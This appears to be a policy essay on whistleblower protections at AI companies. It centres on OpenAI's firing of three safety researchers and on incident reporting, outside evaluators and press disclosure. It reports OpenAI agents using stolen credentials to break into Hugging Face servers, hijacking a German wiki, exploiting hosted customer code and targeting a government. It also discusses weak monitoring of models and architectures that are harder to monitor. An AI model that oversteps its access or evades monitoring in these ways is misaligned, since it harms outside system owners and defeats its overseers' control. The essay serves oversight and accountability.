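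| **Balesni's contact with outsiders** | Gave no details | Board members and executives knew about his work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them |
| **Wang's access to an executive's email** | Gave no details | The company gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

The parties agree that OpenAI fired all three, that Korbak dealt with METR on the company's behalf, and that Wang opened an email not meant for her.

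The main dispute is whether Korbak had permission to share what he told METR. OpenAI says its written policies were clear, and the researchers say staff had long worked by looser norms. Both may be right. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar claim about looser norms in 2024, when OpenAI fired him over a planning document he had sent to outside researchers. If Korbak's job covered sharing everything he told METR, he did not leak anything. He may not have been a whistleblower either, because the letter describes ordinary collaboration rather than a report of wrongdoing.

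At the end of October, the public still did not know what the three researchers had shared or which policy each had broken. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) instead says OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs, which would be more useful to a competitor. The researchers deny being the source of an article in The Information about a new OpenAI architecture that might be harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never asked them about it.

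According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was working at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, at the time. The setting suggests that someone wanted the conversations to stay private, but many people use it for all their chats. It also deletes messages that could have cleared the researchers, who say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

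On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers" OpenAI had fired. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. As members of the minority party, they could not issue a subpoena.

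The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But in November OpenAI announced that METR was one of four outside groups whose staff would assess its safety work from inside the company.

### How the public learned about OpenAI's runaway agents

OpenAI's record of reporting its own incidents is the best available evidence on whether the public can rely on official channels, and it is mixed. The company itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office. OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers and look for information they needed for a task. A letter to Altman released by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) says OpenAI failed to detect the breach for several days.

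Independent researchers were the first to reveal another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI had reportedly known about it for months, and has since acknowledged that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents, Nolan reports.

The technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, told Reuters about another breach, in which an OpenAI model exploited vulnerable code that a customer had written and Modal was hosting, according to Common Dreams. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI hid anything, since victims often describe a breach after the company responsible has told them about it. Around the end of September OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity", including a second case of its agents targeting the Australian government.

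The public learned about the wiki and Modal incidents without a leak. The agents had left traces on other people's computers, and the owners of those computers had never promised OpenAI confidentiality. The two cases show that a company may be slow to admit an incident, but they are little evidence of whether its employees need more people they can report to. If a model had failed a test and stayed on OpenAI's own machines, outsiders would have found no traces.

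Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the New York Times, which the House Democrats cite, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The employees had raised their concerns internally, as every company asks its staff to do, with no effect that outsiders can see. OpenAI's reply to Casar's first letter, on 31 August, did not mention the warnings, and Congress seems to have learned about them from a newspaper.

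### Reports only to the company or the government

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, roughly agrees with most current American law. In a statement quoted by Nolan, he noted that California protects whistleblowers only if they go to the authorities or someone inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside AI safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared.

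People who agree with Bullock can point out that an official has a legal duty to protect a company's secrets and some power to act on a danger. A safety group has no such power, and may have no such duty unless it has signed a contract. A foreign government might also find it easier to steal OpenAI's model designs from a safety group that had received them, because a non-profit with 30 staff probably can't afford OpenAI's level of security. The designs could also reach competitors, since researchers often move between safety groups and AI companies. OpenAI has reason to worry about its own staff too, because the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

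A problem with this position is that officials may not be able to do much with what they hear. Rep. Greg Casar asked OpenAI in August for its logs of the Hugging Face breach, and his office complained in September that the company had not released them. OpenAI's reply referred the lawmakers to reviews by METR and Redwood Research, according to a follow-up letter from his office. Congress was therefore relying on the kind of private group that this position would not let an employee talk to.

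One answer is to strengthen the officials who receive disclosures. By early October, California's attorney general had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over logs that METR could only request. This works well for incidents that have already happened, but less well for a strange test result that only a few dozen specialists could interpret, most of whom work for AI companies or the groups that evaluate them.

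### Adding outside evaluators

A second position would let employees take evidence of danger to vetted outside evaluators. Safety work already depends on such people. OpenAI made it Korbak's job to talk to METR, and he argued in his letter that close communication was essential to building trust. An employee worried about a test could ask METR whether the worry makes sense before going to a regulator, which would spare the regulator many false alarms.

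Vetting the evaluators would matter a great deal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 200 people at a company know a secret and each has a 0.02% chance of leaking it in a year. If 50 evaluators learn the secret and are equally discreet, the expected number of leaks rises from 0.04 a year to 0.05. If each evaluator has a 0.2% chance instead, the expected number rises to 0.14, and the evaluators would be expected to leak more than the company's staff.

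Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate for access, which the companies can withdraw. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days to investigate the Hugging Face breach and drew criticism for allowing so little time and access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may be reluctant to embarrass the company. Many evaluators also have friends or former colleagues at the companies. Balesni, for instance, left Apollo Research for OpenAI, which Apollo is now assessing.

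Lawmakers could reduce these problems by requiring that a public body choose the evaluators and that evaluators pass any serious warning they receive to a regulator. The law could also exclude model weights and full designs from what employees may share.

Such a rule would have helped some of the three researchers more than others. It would probably have protected Korbak if he had given METR evidence of danger. A private chat with disappearing messages would fit the rule poorly, even if Redwood were an approved recipient, because nobody could later check what the employee had disclosed. Balesni's work on commitments between companies would probably fall outside the rule, since a company would be very unlikely to approve its rivals as recipients. Wang's case did not involve evaluators.

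### The press as a last resort

The 2024 Right to Warn letter went further and asked companies not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. Some whistleblower advocates want the law to require this. *International Principles for Whistleblower Legislation*, published in 2013 by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, would protect disclosures to the media or civil-society groups in cases of grave or urgent danger, or when nobody deals with persistent wrongdoing. The EU already has a similar rule.

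American law also gives government employees some of this protection. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled their overnight missions to save money. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, complained to a supervisor and an inspector general's office. When that failed, he told a reporter, and the agency reversed its decision after members of Congress objected. The agency fired him in 2006 for revealing sensitive information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the law protecting federal whistleblowers could cover what he did, because no statute had specifically prohibited the disclosure.

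MacLean's case supports protecting disclosures to the press, because the proper channels had failed and the danger was imminent. But such protection is of limited use to someone who has to wait almost nine years for a ruling, as he did. An AI engineer in the same position would have to guess whether a judge would eventually agree that the danger was serious and that the other channels would not have worked.

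Press leaks can also damage safety work. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the article in The Information undermined their efforts to get companies to limit architectures that people can't monitor. Whoever was behind the article may have wanted the same limits. An employee sees only part of what is going on, and can't take a story back if it helps a rival or spoils a negotiation.

Supporters of a last-resort rule can accept this and still want the rule, provided its conditions are strict. A person could lose protection by revealing more than the danger requires, or by skipping an authority that was able and willing to act. Companies could still fire someone who sent source code to a reporter.

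A rule that allows disclosure to the press as a last resort matters most when the company and the government both want secrecy. Reporting to the government makes sense if the government is independent of the company. But if an agency has asked a company to keep a project secret, the official who receives a complaint about that project may work for the same agency. An inspector general or a congressional committee might still be independent enough, but the public would have no way to check. The rule would not help with classified information unless Congress also changed the criminal law.

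OpenAI and Congress both relied heavily on outside evaluators in 2026, which is a good reason to let evaluators receive disclosures too. The case for protecting disclosures to the press depends on rarer situations, but the ignored warnings about monitoring came close to being one. If those two employees had gone to a reporter in the spring, they might have prevented the breach, but they would have had little legal protection if OpenAI had fired them for it.

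### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Employees have less need to leak if companies must report their own failures. California's SB 53 requires a company to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

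Both deadlines start only when the company notices the breach. If that takes five days, the company would have to tell New York by the eighth day and California by the twentieth. If it never notices, neither state will hear about the breach from the company. Better monitoring would help. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the engineers know there is something to find.

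The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's SB 53 covers incidents that cause actual harm, but also cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents might have met that definition. The agents on the German wiki could easily have fallen outside it, and the law would then never have required OpenAI to report them. The company is also the first to judge whether an incident qualifies.

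In California, reports to the state go to the emergency-services office and are exempt from the public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. Even if officials had to be told the facts within two weeks, customers could therefore learn nothing for a year.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced the first result, a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

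Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI checking whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at training, testing and the models OpenAI uses internally, but under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

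NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible groups, but agreed that it had not kept the September pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its agreement with the White House and left out what Altman had said.

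Some restrictions are reasonable. OpenAI's rules put the assessors in a secure environment on its premises, which addresses much of the worry that spies could steal files from a small non-profit. The rules also cover conflicts of interest and provide for a delay before publication, which could protect other companies while they fix a weakness. Apollo has kept the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused to show it something important, Apollo might not be able to say what it had missed, but it could at least say that its review was incomplete.

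Evaluators with access like an employee's would catch several things that a deadline would not.

| What a company might conceal | Would a reporting deadline catch it? | Would evaluators with employee-like access catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its agents hijacked an outside website | Only if this meets the legal definition, and only officials would hear | Probably, if they can read internal incident reports |
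| A breach it has not noticed | No | Possibly, if they examine the logs themselves |
| Staff warned that monitoring was poor, and managers ignored them | No, because nothing has happened yet | Yes, if staff can speak to them freely |
| It cut the time for safety tests | No | Yes |
| Executives misled Congress about what they knew | No | Probably not, unless they can see executives' messages |
| Its contracts threaten staff who criticise it | No | Perhaps, if staff show them the contracts |

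The six-week pilot, in which outside groups review alignment tests, is unlikely to turn up an old breach, and OpenAI could decline to renew it if it disliked what the groups published. A law could fix this by requiring large developers to host evaluators all year and letting someone other than the developers choose them. Employees would still have reason to leak if executives lied about matters the evaluators never saw.

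Much depends on whether OpenAI's staff will talk to the outside assessors it has let in. OpenAI's rules have a section on discussions with employees. If that section lets staff raise any safety concern with the assessors without asking a manager first, it could do more to reduce leaks than giving the assessors access to models. Korbak was METR's official contact at OpenAI and, by his account, lost his job over how he communicated with METR. Until OpenAI explains what he did wrong, a cautious employee might answer the assessors' questions but volunteer nothing.
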